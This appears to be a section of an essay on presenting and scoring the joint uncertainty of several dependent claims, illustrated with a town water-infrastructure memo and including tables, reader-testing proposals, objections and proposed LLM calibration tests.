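| Claim | If the town grows as forecast | Overall | Also depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Repairing leaks and saving water will not close the gap | 98% | 90% | Water use, engineer's survey |
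| 7. Water revenue will cover the loan repayments | 98% | 90% | Water use, interest rates |
| 8. Household bills will rise by less than 10% | 98% | 90% | Interest rates, claim 7 |
| 9. The northern district will need a new main pipe by 2036 | 98% | 90% | Engineer's survey |

Only the first label is conditional on growth, so a reader who learns that the town is growing quickly can switch from the second column to the first. Neither label allows for a change in water use or interest rates, so the writer has to mention these in words, as EFSA's experts do with uncertainties they can't include in a figure. The 32% is approximate because it was calculated as if the forecast were the only link between the claims. If claim 9 proves false, confidence in claim 2 should fall a little further than that, since the survey behind both may be wrong.

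### What has been tested on readers

Researchers have tested some elements of this page, but never together. Villavicencio and colleagues tested a single number for a whole answer, which made people slightly less confident in their own answers but no more accurate. They also tested a diagram as one way to show links between statements. U-Lens, which included a short, ranked list of things to check, reduced wasted checks. The psychology experiments on repeated sources suggest that readers use information about a shared origin when it is clear, at least in short tasks.

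None of these experiments tested a list of assumptions with the claims that depend on each, paired conditional and overall labels, or instructions for revising several claims at once. These parts of the page deal most directly with dependence between claims, and the support for them comes from arithmetic and from practice in other fields.

Institutions have had to make similar choices with little evidence. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019) recommends presenting uncertainty to the public in different layers for three kinds of audience, from people who want a short news story to technical readers who want the full analysis. Hart and colleagues acknowledge that research on how best to do this is limited, and that some of their advice rests on judgment and reasoning.

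Researchers could test the page directly by giving one group the memo with ten labels of 90% and another group the new version. They would then tell both groups that claim 9 had proved false for unknown reasons and ask how likely claim 7 now was. The right answer is about 32%. If the second group also answered 90%, the page would have failed at its main purpose. The researchers should also count how often people consult other sources, in case the list of assumptions discourages checking, as the diagram did.

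### Objections to the page

One objection is that it gives busy people more to read. Eight users of U-Lens complained about this, and a council member may have twenty other documents that week. But U-Lens also reduced the time people needed and their reported mental effort, because they no longer had to work out where to start. The memo's page could have a similar effect, since it replaces ten apparently separate doubts with one main doubt and a few smaller ones. Layering the memo also helps, because someone who reads only the first two paragraphs learns what to do and what could make that advice wrong. A more serious risk is that readers will trust the page instead of checking anything. The best available answer is to point them to outside evidence, such as the record of building permits.

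Another objection is that figures like 88% and 98% look more exact than they are. An author can deal with this by showing how much the result changes with the inputs. If the chance of growth could be anywhere from 80% to 95%, the chance that building is right ranges from 80% to 93%, and the advice stays the same. For an author who is that unsure, "between 80% and 93%" is a more honest headline than "88%". Leaving out the numbers wouldn't remove the false precision, because a reader who multiplies ten separate labels assumes a correlation of exactly zero, which nobody who knew about the forecast would choose.

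Sometimes nobody can estimate the dependence, and this is the hardest objection to answer. The author may have no idea how many claims would still be true if growth were slow, but she can list the claims that use the forecast. This requires no probabilities, and anyone can check the list by changing the population and redoing the calculations. The labels alone also show that the chance of five or more false claims is at most 20%, so a town that could accept that risk doesn't need to know more. But if the town could accept a risk of 5% and not 15%, its decision depends on something the author can't estimate, and she should say so in the headline.

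A neat list of three assumptions may also discourage readers from looking for a fourth. A report can easily include a line inviting readers to add to the list, although nobody has tested whether this helps.

### Scoring several claims together

If AI systems start to publish joint probabilities, someone will have to check whether they are accurate. Tests that score each claim separately can't do this, because the memo labels each of its ten claims 90% whether its author assumed the claims were independent or relied on a shared forecast.

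A *logarithmic score* for the whole set can tell the two apart. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the author gave to the exact combination of true and false claims that occurred. The score is never above zero, and closer to zero is better. An author gets the best expected score by stating the probabilities she really believes. For the two versions of the memo, the scores are:

| What happens | Author assumed independence | Author assumed a shared forecast |
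|---|---|---|
| All ten claims are true | −1.05 | −0.31 |
| Only claim 9 is false | −3.25 | −4.20 |
| Only claims 2 and 9 are true | −18.6 | −7.3 |

The author who assumed independence scores better when a single claim fails. But if the claims share the forecast in the way the memo describes, her average score over many memos is −3.25, worse than the other author's −1.68. The scores are comparable only if both authors judged the same claims, since anyone can score well on a short list of easy ones.

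A simpler test treats a statement about the whole as one more claim. The memo could include "At most one of the ten claims is false (88%)". A tester would collect many such 88% statements from different reports and check whether about 88% are true. This is ordinary calibration, and a town council could understand it. It checks only one feature of the joint probabilities, but the decision may depend on that feature.

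Conditional labels are slower to test. A tester can check the 18% chance that claim 7 is true if growth is slow only in towns that grow slowly. If growth is slow one time in ten, the tester needs about 300 memos to get 30 useful cases.

Waiting until 2040 isn't practical either, so the first tests will need questions with known answers. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) built tasks such as matrix multiplication, where a long answer has only one correct form and a program can check every part. Across more than 50 models, confidence scores often failed to separate right from wrong for single items, such as one number in a matrix, but did better for whole lines. The researchers also altered earlier parts of an answer and found that later errors depended mainly on how much of the preceding text was correct,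 and less on the part just before.

Because the program marks every item, the same tasks could show whether a model can predict which of its errors will occur together. But arithmetic mistakes are a poor substitute for wrong forecasts about a town. A closer test would give an agent only documents from before 2010, ask it for memos about what would happen to real towns by 2020, and compare its joint probabilities with what happened. The tester would have to choose towns obscure enough that the model hadn't learned the outcomes in training.
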